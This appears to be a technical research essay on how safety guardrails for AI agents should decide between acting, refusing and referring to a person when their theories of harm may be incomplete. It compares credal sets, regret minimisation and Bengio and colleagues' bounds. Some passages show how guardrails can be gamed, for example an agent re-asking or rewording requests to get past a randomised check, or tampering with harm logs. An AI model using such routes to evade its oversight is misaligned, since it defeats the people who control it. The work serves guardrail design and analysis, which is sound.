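Dilation happens when new evidence widens a probability range whatever the evidence turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Roger White. Somebody takes a statement you know nothing about and writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement showing, so it landed heads only if the statement is true. Since you have no idea whether it is, your probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up.

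The contamination model has the same problem in a milder form. Pelessoni and Vicig show that updating such a model on evidence produces another model of the same kind. If m is the probability of the evidence under the represented theories, the new residual is

r / (r + (1 − r)m).

This is the earlier formula for updating the residual with x set to 1, because the set includes a Q that gave the evidence probability 1. Any evidence to which the represented theories gave a probability below 1 therefore increases r.

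For the hospital update with r = 0.005, the upper end of the range is 0.0076, and Gamma-maximin approves. Suppose the guardrail then reads a line in the server's log that says 0 or 1. Every represented theory treats the two digits as equally likely and unrelated to the update. Whichever digit appears, the residual rises to almost 0.01 and the range becomes 0.0026 to 0.0125, so the guardrail refuses. This happens because one possible Q predicts a 0 and certain harm, another predicts a 1 and certain harm, and either digit is evidence for one of them.

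Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the well-known Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. The hospital's guardrail would approve the update if it didn't read the log, but it is certain to refuse if it does.

Defenders of credal sets reply that every distribution in the set has been updated correctly. The distributions differ on what the digit indicates, so conditioning on it makes their probabilities of harm differ as well. This is a reasonable defence of the belief, but it doesn't make the guardrail more usable, since a real log contains thousands of such lines. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) examines when dilation occurs. Dilation requires the set to leave open some dependence between the observation and the event, so a designer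 can prevent it by restricting Q.

The simplest fix is to rebuild the range from the new p and a separately measured r after each observation, instead of updating the whole credal set. This again assumes that x = m, which is reasonable for a meaningless digit but not for a surprising error message.

### Beliefs too open to learn

A set can also be so open that evidence has no effect on it. Suppose there are two hypotheses, the first gives the evidence a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. If the first starts with probability h, Bayes' rule gives it

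0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)).

If h starts at 0.5, the evidence raises it to 0.9. But if h can start anywhere from 0 to 1, it can also end anywhere in that range, and the reasoner has learned nothing from the evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is quite general.

If the set includes priors of every strength, it can prevent experience from narrowing a guardrail's interval for q. A prior worth s harms in t imaginary cases gives an estimate of s/(t + n) after n clean cases. One prior in the set might be worth 990,000 harms in a million imaginary cases, and after 3,000 clean cases it would still put q at about 0.99.

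Walley answered that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn, but that nearly vacuous priors can lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, the designer can fix t at 2 and let s be anything from 0 to 2. The range for q still starts at 0 to 1, but after n clean cases its upper end is 2/(2 + n). After four clean cases, the upper end is 0.33, below the hospital's break-even rate of 0.37. With t = 10, it would take 17 clean cases to get below that rate. Choosing t means judging how quickly to trust a clean record, which is easier to discuss than a bare guess at q.

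Another remedy is to drop the members of the set that predicted the evidence much worse than the best member did. This departs from the usual updating rule, but it guarantees that the range can narrow as the record grows.

### Credal sets in machine learning

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) construct credal sets by this kind of selection. They keep every distribution under which the data are at least α times as probable as under the best-fitting one. If a car has crossed a stretch of road k times without crashing, the probability of that record is (1 − c)ᵏ for a crash probability of c per crossing, so the set contains every c up to 1 − α^(1/k). With α at 0.05, this limit is roughly 3/k for large k, the same as the rule of three. After ten clean crossings, the set contains every crash probability up to 26%.

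They test the approach on a simulated car that plans its route from a fixed set of past observations. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and a longer one avoids them. The short route is better on average, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. One planner maximises average reward using the best-fitting crash probabilities, and it always takes the short route. A second planner also uses the best-fitting probabilities but concentrates on the worst outcomes. It still drives into the hazard until the data include a crash, because until then its estimated crash probability is zero. A third planner also concentrates on the worst outcomes but uses a credal set, and it never crashes, however few observations of the hazard it has.

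If the three squares are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 10%, and five crossings of one square pass without a crash 59% of the time. Short clean records like this are common, and they make the single estimate misleading. But all three planners already include crashes as a possibility and record which squares have few observations. The credal set protects against an unreliable estimate of a hazard the planner represents, while r has to cover hazards that no theory includes.

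For image classification, Löhr and colleagues give an input a wider credal set when the system has less similar training data. They train a classifier on one collection of images and use the uncertainty of its credal sets to detect images from a different but similar collection. The uncertainty is higher for a random image from the second collection than for one from the first 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best earlier methods they tested.

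A guardrail could adapt this to give each action its own residual, so that an update unlike any previous one gets a wider range than a routine one. The weak point is the measure of similarity, since Löhr and colleagues say their method depends on the quality of the network's internal representation. That representation might barely change when one line of an update changes. Löhr and colleagues also leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports no consensus on how to construct credal sets in a principled way that is practical at scale.

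### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to fully describe the world. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over an action's outcomes instead of a single distribution, and the agent evaluates the action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

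*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but not the behaviour of people, who may also react to the robot's past actions. A hypothesis can be precise about the objects and allow a wide set of distributions for the people. It counts as true if the actual distribution always falls within the set, even if that distribution is chosen adversarially and depends on the agent's past actions.

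Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each hypothesis, let v be the highest expected reward that some action guarantees against every distribution the hypothesis allows. The agent's regret over T rounds is

T × v − expected total reward,

calculated for the least favourable environment consistent with the hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually comes close to v or exceeds it. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent then does about as well as the most favourable of them promises.

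Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on regret for two types of problem. In one, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most H√(S³AT), while the earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode shrinks by a factor of 10, and the earlier one by a factor of about 4.6.

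This is a weaker assumption than Cohen and Hutter's, whose agent needs a complete copy of the true world-model in its set. A guardrail designer might include the hypothesis that installing a signed update keeps the records with probability at least 0.99, without specifying the rest of the server's behaviour. But at least one hypothesis still has to be true. A hypothesis that allows every outcome after every action is certain to be true, but its v is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same growth in T for the episodic problem.

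The guarantee also concerns average reward over many rounds, so it allows the agent to make mistakes while it learns, which is a serious limitation when harm is irreversible. If losing the hospital's records would reduce the reward to zero in every later round, a true hypothesis must allow zero reward after every action, because it has to describe those later rounds too. Its v is then zero, so an agent that destroys the records on the first day still satisfies the bound.

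## Comparing where each rule moves the line between acting and refusing

The three rules often lead to the same decision. The table shows the largest represented estimate, p, at which each rule approves an action under the hospital's threshold of 0.01, and its decision on the update, whose p is 0.0026. The interval rule here lets q take any value from 0 to 1 and refers undecided actions to a person.

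| Rule | Approves up to, r = 0.005 | Approves up to, r = 0.02 | Update, r = 0.005 | Update, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.0050 | nothing | approve | refuse |
| Base-rate, b = 0.001 | 0.01005 | 0.0102 | approve | approve |
| Base-rate, b = 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.0082 | approve | approve |
| Interval | 0.0050, then refers up to 0.01005 | nothing, but refers up to 0.0102 | approve | refer |

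The worst-case rule and the interval rule approve exactly the same actions. They differ over the rest, because the worst-case rule refuses some actions that the interval rule would send to a person. The lower edge of the referral band is the limit for a base rate of 1, and the upper edge is the limit for a base rate of 0. Every possible base rate therefore puts its limit somewhere in the band. Below the band all the rules approve, and above it they all refuse, so the choice of rule matters only for actions inside it. (These limits assume a guardrail that averages over its theories.)

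### Which inputs matter to which rule

The worst-case rule depends most on r. Raising r from 0.005 to 0.02 adds 0.015 to the update's total harm probability under that rule, but only about 0.0015 under a base rate of 0.1. With a base rate b, r and b affect the total mainly through their product rb, the share of all actions that are both unexplained and harmful. For example, r = 0.02 with b = 0.1 and r = 0.005 with b = 0.4 both give rb = 0.002, and the update's totals are nearly equal, at 0.00455 and 0.00459.

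This is useful because a designer may know the product better than either factor alone. The hospital's update records, for example, put an upper limit of 0.003 on rb. If the new update resembles the earlier ones, its total is at most about 0.0056 with either residual, well below the threshold.

A designer can also calculate how large r would have to be to change the verdict. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) similarly calculate how much hidden bias a study could have before its result no longer justified adopting a public policy outright. For the hospital update, the worst-case rule switches to refusal at r = 0.0074, and the base-rate rule with b = 0.1 switches at r = 0.076. With b = 0.001, the base-rate rule never switches, because b is below p and a larger r lowers the total. The worst-case rule therefore acts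 at the lower estimate of r, 0.005, and refuses at the higher one, 0.02, while the base-rate rule acts at both.

The width of the referral band, r/(1 − r), depends only on r. Changing C just moves the band, although part of it can fall below zero, where there are no actions. With C at 0.1 and r at 0.02, the band runs from 0.082 to 0.102, and the guardrail approves most ordinary actions automatically. With C at 0.001, it refers everything up to about 0.001 and approves nothing. Using a base rate of even 0.1 would then make it refuse every action, because rb alone is twice the threshold. The rules nearly agree when C is many times r, but they can differ completely when C is close to r or below it.

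The band is wide because the interval rule assumes little. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, split a population's average into a part from respondents, whose answers are known, and a part from non-respondents, whose answers are missing. This is the guardrail's formula, with non-respondents in place of the missing theories. If the missing answers can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the range of possible averages is as wide as the share of non-respondents. Researchers often remove this range by assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents, which is the same as setting q equal to p.

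Dominitz and Manski criticise this habit and cite a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. But they also warn against ignoring credible information, which they call nihilism. A hospital with years of update records would make that mistake if it let q range from 0 to 1.

### What a wrong decision would cost

The limits show only where the rules disagree. Regret measures how much is lost by choosing wrongly, as judged once q is known. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 because he objected to considering only the worst cases. Adding iron to Hansson's lake was the option that minimised the largest regret.

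Because C = g/L, the benefit g equals CL. If the total harm probability turned out to be P, approving would be worth (C − P)L on average and refusing would be worth 0. The regrets are therefore

- (P − C)L for approving, if P is above C, and otherwise 0;
- (C − P)L for refusing, if P is below C, and otherwise 0.

Suppose P can lie anywhere between a lower end P₁ and an upper end P₂, with C between them. Approving has its largest regret at the upper end, and refusing has its largest at the lower end. Approving has the smaller maximum, or an equal one, when P₂ − C ≤ C − P₁, which is to say when

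(P₁ + P₂)/2 ≤ C.

The guardrail should approve when the midpoint of the range is at or below the threshold. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, the midpoint is (1 − r)p + r/2, so the verdict is the same as with a base rate of one half. Dominitz and Manski (2025) give the same result in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* for a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat aggressively, knowing only a range for the probability of illness.

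For the update with r = 0.02, the harm probability ranges from 0.0025 to 0.0225. The largest regret is 0.0125L for acting and 0.0075L for refusing, so the guardrail should refuse. L is 100 times the update's benefit, so these regrets are 1.25 and 0.75 times that benefit. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for wrong decisions. Regret doesn't include bad luck. If the true harm probability was 0.003 and the update destroyed the records anyway, approving it was still the right decision, so the regret is zero.

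Minimising the largest regret is less strict than the worst-case rule. With r = 0.005, it approves actions with p up to 0.0075, compared with 0.0050 under the worst-case rule. It refuses everything only when r exceeds 2C, rather than C. For the hospital update, it switches from approval to refusal at an r of about 0.015.

Even division also gave a base rate of one half, but splitting "records kept" into two outcomes changed that figure. The regret calculation uses only the ends of the range, so relabelling outcomes doesn't affect it. It also avoids Elga's complaint about using the midpoint, because it doesn't treat one half as a belief about q. It arrives at the midpoint by giving equal weight to the largest loss from each kind of mistake.

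### What minimising regret assumes

The criterion depends heavily on the ends of the range, which may be unrealistic. Opocher notes that critics often make this objection to minimax methods, and suggests recalculating the worst case using only the possibilities that remain after the data come in. For the hospital, the extremes are that unexplained updates never lose records or always do. If past cases narrow q to between 0.1 and 0.4, the largest regret falls to 0.0005L for approving and 0.0055L for refusing. The guardrail should then approve, although the interval rule would still refer the update because the upper end of the range is slightly above C.

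Minimising the largest regret also assumes that the designer has no credible weights for different values of q. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, compares policies by their largest regret across different models and, as an alternative, by their average regret. For a choice between approving and refusing, minimising the average regret gives the base-rate rule with b equal to the average of q, and a designer who can defend such an average should use it.

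A deeper difficulty is that decision theory needs a complete list of possibilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, says that it does not try to address alternatives nobody has conceived of. The residual is meant to cover exactly those alternatives. The guardrail avoids part of this problem because harm is a yes-or-no event, so its probability under any missing theory must lie between 0 and 1. But a missing theory could also change the size of the loss or the benefit, and the calculation takes both as known. Manski adds that when no option is best under every possibility, a decision rule can make a choice reasonable but cannot show that it is optimal.

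The midpoint result also assumes that the guardrail must give a definite yes or no. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) shows that choosing at random can reduce the largest regret. For the hospital, the best random policy refuses the update with a probability of about 0.63, which lowers the largest regret from 0.0075L to about 0.0047L. If the guardrail made a new draw for each request, an agent could exploit this by asking again, and three attempts would give it a 75% chance of approval. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to draw once, keep to the result, and recognise a reworded request as the same action.

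The option to refer an update to an engineer also changes the comparison. Suppose again that the loss from an engineer's check equals half the update's benefit. With r = 0.02, referring has the smallest maximum regret as long as the engineer catches at least 45% of dangerous updates. Under gamma-maximin, referring is best only if the engineer catches at least about 79%.

### A procedure for choosing

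A designer should begin by asking whether refusal is safe, because the answer can change C. Dominitz and Manski give a threshold formula that allows for losses from either choice. If refusing causes an expected loss of d that approving would prevent, the formula becomes

C = (g + d)/L.

Suppose the update closes a security hole that would otherwise give attackers a 1% chance of destroying the records. With g = 1 and L = 100, d is also 1, and the threshold doubles to 0.02. At r = 0.02, the worst-case rule still refuses, but the midpoint of 0.0125 is now low enough for the regret criterion to approve. This adjustment covers only known dangers of refusing. If unknown dangers are as likely on both sides, r cancels out, as before. Bengio and colleagues build the comparison into their 2026 design by measuring how far acting would raise the log-odds of harm above those for abstaining. (The odds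 are P/(1 − P), and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

Once C is settled, the designer can compare it with r. If r is much smaller than C, the worst-case rule is a good starting point because it needs no evidence about q and sacrifices little. The other rules would also approve any action it approves. If r is above C, the worst-case rule is unusable because it refuses everything. Similarly, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in the policy-choice problems they study, maximin keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

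If the worst-case rule doesn't approve an action, the designer next needs to check whether comparable cases exist. These cases should involve failed explanations, or at least let the designer put an upper bound on how often such failures caused harm, and they should reflect the agent's own choice of actions. The designer often doesn't need a precise base rate. The hospital's records were enough to approve the update because they put q below the break-even rate. If the break-even rate had fallen inside the range of q that the records supported, the hospital would have needed either more evidence or a person's judgement.

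That judgement helps only if the person can answer in time and can find out something the guardrail doesn't know. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that deferring to an error-prone supervisor is never the best choice for an AI that is certain of the payoffs. The supervisor will sometimes choose to act and sometimes not, so the average result is worse than always taking the better option. A guardrail is uncertain about harm, so it can gain from asking a person.

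The designer should also measure how often reviewers make mistakes and what their time costs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses both quantities to calculate break-even thresholds for sending cases to experts. The designer should count the harm from delay too. Even if the engineer never made a mistake, referring the hospital update would be worthwhile only if the update's value exceeded the combined burden of the review and the wait. Waiting overnight may do almost no harm if the update is routine, but a great deal if it fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

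If there are no comparable cases and nobody can answer in time, the designer needs a default. Refusing is better when waiting is safe, because the hospital can install the update tomorrow but may never recover lost records. When waiting is dangerous, the designer can include that danger in C and minimise the largest regret. For the security fix, this means installing it tonight, preferably after making a backup.

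## Building the rule into existing guardrail designs

The comparison so far assumed that the guardrail averages over its theories. Some published designs instead use the plausible theory that gives the action the highest probability of harm, and a newer one measures how much riskier it is to act than to abstain. Depending on the design, the same unexplained probability can block an action, have no effect, or make the guardrail approve an action it would otherwise have refused.

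### Bounds on the true harm probability

An average of the theories' harm estimates can be far too low if the one theory that predicts harm is true but has little weight. Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a figure that the true harm probability is unlikely to exceed, as long as the true theory has a prior above zero.

Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability under that theory, then selects the theory with the largest product, called the "cautious" theory. With enough data, the true harm probability is no higher than the harm probability under the cautious theory.

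The proof takes only a few steps. Let the true theory have weight w and harm probability h, and let the cautious theory have weight w′ and harm probability h′. With enough data, the true theory outweighs every other, so w is at least w′. The cautious theory has the largest product, so w′ × h′ is at least w × h. Together these give

w × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w × h,

and dividing by w shows that h′ is at least h.

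The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose one theory predicts a loss rate of 0.005 and another predicts 0.001, and a guardrail can distinguish them only from whether updates lose records. If the true rate is 0.005 and the theories start with equal weights, the correct theory typically takes about 1,100 updates to become 100 times as probable as the other.

A guardrail's observations are also rarely independent, because an agent's actions affect what it encounters later. Propositions 4.3 and 4.5 drop the independence assumption, but their guarantees can fail with probability up to δ. Both rely on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δπ, where π is its prior weight.

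The proof of this fact uses the reciprocal of the weight. This reciprocal cannot rise on average when the true theory generates the data, so Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level and make money on average.

Proposition 4.3 follows almost at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most

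(largest product of weight and harm probability) / (δπ).

This bound is often useless. For the hospital update, the largest product is 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002. If π is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.002/(0.01 × 0.05) = 4, which tells us nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

Proposition 4.5 gives a stronger bound by using a shortlist of theories. The guardrail ranks its theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. If α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step. The true harm probability is then no higher than the highest harm probability given by any theory on the shortlist.

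δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and α determines how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail stops considering it. A designer can choose both, but can't confirm that α is small enough because nobody knows π, the true theory's prior. If π is one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Bengio and colleagues add that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior.

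### What happens when the true theory has no prior

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show why the prior must be above zero. The coin is fair, but the only two theories on the list put the chance of heads equally far above and below one half, for example at 60% and 40%. With equal priors, a difference of ten between heads and tails after 100 tosses, which is quite ordinary, makes one theory about 58 times as probable as the other. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 is just as ordinary, and the ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

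The guardrail puts almost all its probability on one wrong theory, later moves it to the other, and keeps switching between them forever. If only one of the theories predicts that an action is harmful, the guardrail's verdict on that action switches too. More data makes the false certainty stronger, so a designer can't take a confident posterior as a sign that the list of theories is complete.

### The exploding bandit

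The paper tests its bounds in the game mentioned earlier, a "bandit" problem (one like choosing among slot machines) in which too high a reward sets off an explosion and ends the episode. In each episode, the agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same kind sets the rewards. An action's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and every reward includes random noise. The agent prefers actions that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion, so its goal conflicts with safety.

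There are 1,024 possible hidden lists. Each is a theory, and all start with the same prior. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an action when its harm estimate exceeds C:

- an averaging guardrail, which uses the posterior average;
- a Proposition 3.3 guardrail, which uses the cautious theory's estimate;
- a Proposition 4.5 guardrail, which uses the highest estimate on the shortlist;
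- a "cheating" guardrail, which knows the hidden list and uses the true harm probability.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when C was small enough but many when C was 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of blowing up. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at small values of C but many at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

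The Proposition 4.5 guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the shortlist shrinks to little more than the most probable theory, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail showed the overcaution described earlier, and both deaths and rewards were low even at larger values of C. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as a Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α, although the game violates its assumption of independent data.

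Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the highest estimate on the shortlist was above the true harm probability. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/π. With π at 1/1,024, this bound is above zero only when α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the actual frequency was far higher than the bound. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, so a reviewer should check the dangerous ones separately.

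The experiment provides useful evidence about how to set α, but it can't show how a guardrail performs when the correct theory is missing, because the guardrail's theories included every possible hidden list.

### The residual as a switch

Suppose a designer adds the catch-all hypothesis to the list as if it were one more theory, with weight 0.02 and harm probability 1. For the hospital update, the theory that the update only replaces program files then has weight 0.588 and harm probability 0.001. The theory that it also rewrites database tables has weight 0.392 and harm probability 0.005.

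An averaging guardrail estimates 0.0225 and refuses, as before. A Proposition 3.3 guardrail compares the products, about 0.0006 for the program-files theory, 0.002 for the table-rewriting theory and 0.02 for the catch-all. It selects the catch-all as its cautious theory because that product is the largest, takes 1 as its estimate, and refuses at any C below 1.

A Proposition 4.5 guardrail keeps the catch-all on its shortlist if α is at most 0.02, and then it also gets an estimate of 1. If α is higher, it drops the catch-all and approves on 0.005, exactly as if there were no residual. (Above 0.4 it drops the table-rewriting theory too and approves on 0.001.)

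Lowering the residual harm rate, q, doesn't make these designs behave like the averaging design. The last column shows how high q can be before each guardrail refuses the update.

| Design, with r = 0.02 and C = 0.01 | Estimate without the residual | Estimate with q = 1 | Approves while q is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.0026 | 0.0225 | 0.37 |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.098 |
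| Proposition 4.5, α up to 0.02 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Proposition 4.5, α between 0.02 and 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |

An averaging guardrail weights q by r. In the designs that take a maximum, the residual determines whether the guardrail selects the catch-all and uses the whole of q as its estimate, or ignores the catch-all. A base rate of 0.1, which did not cause refusal in the averaging guardrail, is enough to cause it in the second and third rows.

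For the Proposition 3.3 guardrail with q = 1, the switch is at r = 0.002, so it would refuse the update even at the lower estimate of r, 0.005, where the ordinary worst-case rule approves it. It can also favour the more dangerous of two actions. Suppose r is 0.005 and the guardrail has only one theory about another action, with a harm probability of 0.009. The product for that theory is about 0.009, which exceeds the catch-all's 0.005, so the guardrail uses 0.009 and approves. The hospital update looks safer under every theory, but its largest product is only 0.002, so the guardrail uses the catch-all and refuses. It also refuses to allow reading the server's clock at any r above zero, although the harm probability is zero under every theory.

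The Proposition 4.5 guardrail has a different problem. Its guarantee requires α to be less than δπ, where π is the true theory's prior. With δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.02 whenever π is below 0.4, and realistic theories have far lower priors than that. An α this low puts the catch-all on the shortlist for every action, and with q = 1 the guardrail refuses them all. Raising α above r makes the guardrail usable again, but the residual then has no effect and the condition for the guarantee almost certainly fails.

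The switch also depends on how finely the theories are divided. If the guardrail had 500 equally probable theories instead of two, each would have a weight of about 0.002, so the catch-all would be by far the heaviest entry and would make the shortlist at any α.

### Adding the residual after the maximum

A better approach is to keep the catch-all out of the contest. The guardrail can find the highest harm probability on a shortlist of represented theories, call it h, and only then calculate

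(1 − r)h + rq.

For the hospital update, h is 0.005. With q = 1, the total is 0.00998 if r is 0.005 and 0.0249 if r is 0.02, so the guardrail narrowly approves the update at the lower residual and refuses it at the higher one. With a base rate of 0.1 instead, the totals are 0.0055 and 0.0069, and the guardrail approves in both cases. The residual again has a gradual effect, and the guardrail still applies the cautious bounds to the represented theories.

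The rule also needs to allow for δ, the chance that the bound fails. A δ of 0.05 is five times the hospital's threshold, so accepting it while worrying about an r of 0.005 would be inconsistent.

Taking the maximum has an advantage over averaging when data cannot separate two theories. Bengio and colleagues describe a theory in which harm means actual harm and another in which it means recorded harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can favour the theory about actual harm. Suppose the theory about records is ten bits shorter, which gives it 1,024 times the weight, and the agent proposes to tamper with the log. If tampering is harmful only under the theory about actual harm, an averaging guardrail gets a harm probability of about 0.001 and approves. A guardrail that takes the maximum refuses, provided α is low enough to keep both theories on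 its shortlist.

### Why the proofs do not cover a catch-all

The proofs also don't cover treating the catch-all as a theory. In the paper, a theory is a complete probability distribution over everything the guardrail might observe. The guardrail needs this distribution to update the theory's weight, and the proofs depend on it too. For example, the argument that the reciprocal of the true theory's weight cannot rise on average requires each theory's probabilities for the next observation to add up to one. The catch-all doesn't give any such probabilities.

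A designer could supply predictions for the catch-all, for instance by having it give every yes-or-no observation a probability of 0.5. The proofs would then apply, but to a different hypothesis, that each observation is a fair coin flip. If the represented theories gave each of 20 observations a probability of 0.9, the catch-all's weight would fall from 0.02 to less than one in a million, even though nobody had learned that the list of theories was complete.

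Another option is to fix r by hand and assign it a harm probability of 1. If the true theory is on the list, the bound in Proposition 4.5 still holds but requires a slightly smaller α. If the true theory is missing, the guardrail provides only the trivial bound of 1 on the harm probability while the switch is on, and no bound while it is off.

Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Among their open questions, they ask for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesianism has proofs for such partial hypotheses, but only about average reward. The bounds in the revised version of Bengio and colleagues' paper, published at a conference on uncertainty in AI in July 2025, still assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability.

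### Comparing acting with abstaining

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail design compares two harm probabilities with each other instead of comparing one with C. The designers specify a harmful event, and a trained predictor estimates its probability twice, once supposing that the system releases an output and once supposing that it withholds the output. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds and withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more. (This α is a trigger level, unrelated to the shortlist.) For an agent's guardrail, releasing an output corresponds to letting an action go ahead.

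The paper doesn't include a catch-all hypothesis, but the effect of adding one is easy to calculate. If the probability of harm is 0.002 for an action and 0.001 for abstaining, the action raises the log-odds of harm by 0.69, because the odds roughly double. The effect of adding a residual of 0.01 depends heavily on the harm rates assumed for it.

| Residual harm rate if acting / if abstaining | Harm probability if acting | Harm probability if abstaining | Rise in log-odds |
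|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.01198 | 0.01099 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.00298 | 0.00199 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 / 0.01 | 0.00298 | 0.00109 | 1.01 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.01198 | 0.00099 | 2.50 |

If the trigger is 0.5, the guardrail blocks the action when there is no residual but approves it when the designer assumes the residual means certain harm for both acting and abstaining. That assumption was the most cautious one in an averaging guardrail, but it makes this guardrail more permissive. Log-odds measure relative change, and adding the same amount to two small probabilities brings their ratio closer to 1. An equal residual on both sides cancelled out in the earlier comparison, which subtracted one harm probability from the other, but here it removes most of the known difference between acting and abstaining from the comparison.

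Assuming certain harm only if the agent acts instead raises the log-odds by 2.50. The effect is even stronger for very rare harms. If the probability of harm is two in a billion when the agent acts and one in a billion when it abstains, the rise is again 0.69. Adding a residual of one in a million, with certain harm assumed only on the acting side, increases the rise to about 6.9. Rare harms therefore require an extremely small residual, though the trigger need not be extremely small.

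A designer therefore has to set two residual harm rates and justify any difference between them. Equal rates make sense if unknown faults are no more likely to do harm when the agent acts than when it abstains. For reading the server's clock, equal rates give a rise of zero, so the guardrail correctly allows the action. For the hospital update, the old version's two uneventful years support a lower rate for abstaining. Whatever the rates, the guardrail should log both harm probabilities along with the rise, because a rise of 0.09 could mean that an action is nearly harmless or that a large residual is masking its danger.

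### What the 2026 safety argument leaves open

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm too far. That definition uses the Bayesian posterior's probabilities, so if the posterior overlooks a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly still counts as safe. The theorem does not establish whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, which the paper leaves as a separate question.

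Formally, the posterior always includes the true explanation, because the paper requires at least one correct causal model in its class. It supports this requirement by allowing models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. But a very long model has a tiny prior, and a real network may never produce it. Even if it does, a theory with a weight of one in a million adds at most one in a million to an average. This failure differs from the one r covers, because the theory is on the list but has too little weight.

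The theorem also concerns a kind of harm that requires many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error were independent and made by one predictor in 100, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues present this as a rough heuristic for why they expect such predictors to be rare. However, a single mistaken approval is enough to lose the hospital's records to an unknown fault. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, acknowledges that the argument doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. It also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

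Another open case is when abstaining is itself risky, which needs its own analysis of the threshold. Bengio and colleagues also set a separate limit on the risk over a whole deployment.

The design includes a safety margin for the network's error in approximating the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suppose that the network's answer is probably within some distance of the exact value. If the network gives 0.0026 and the error is at most 0.003, the exact posterior probability is at most 0.0056. More computing power shrinks this margin towards zero, but not the part of the residual that comes from explanations missing from the posterior itself.

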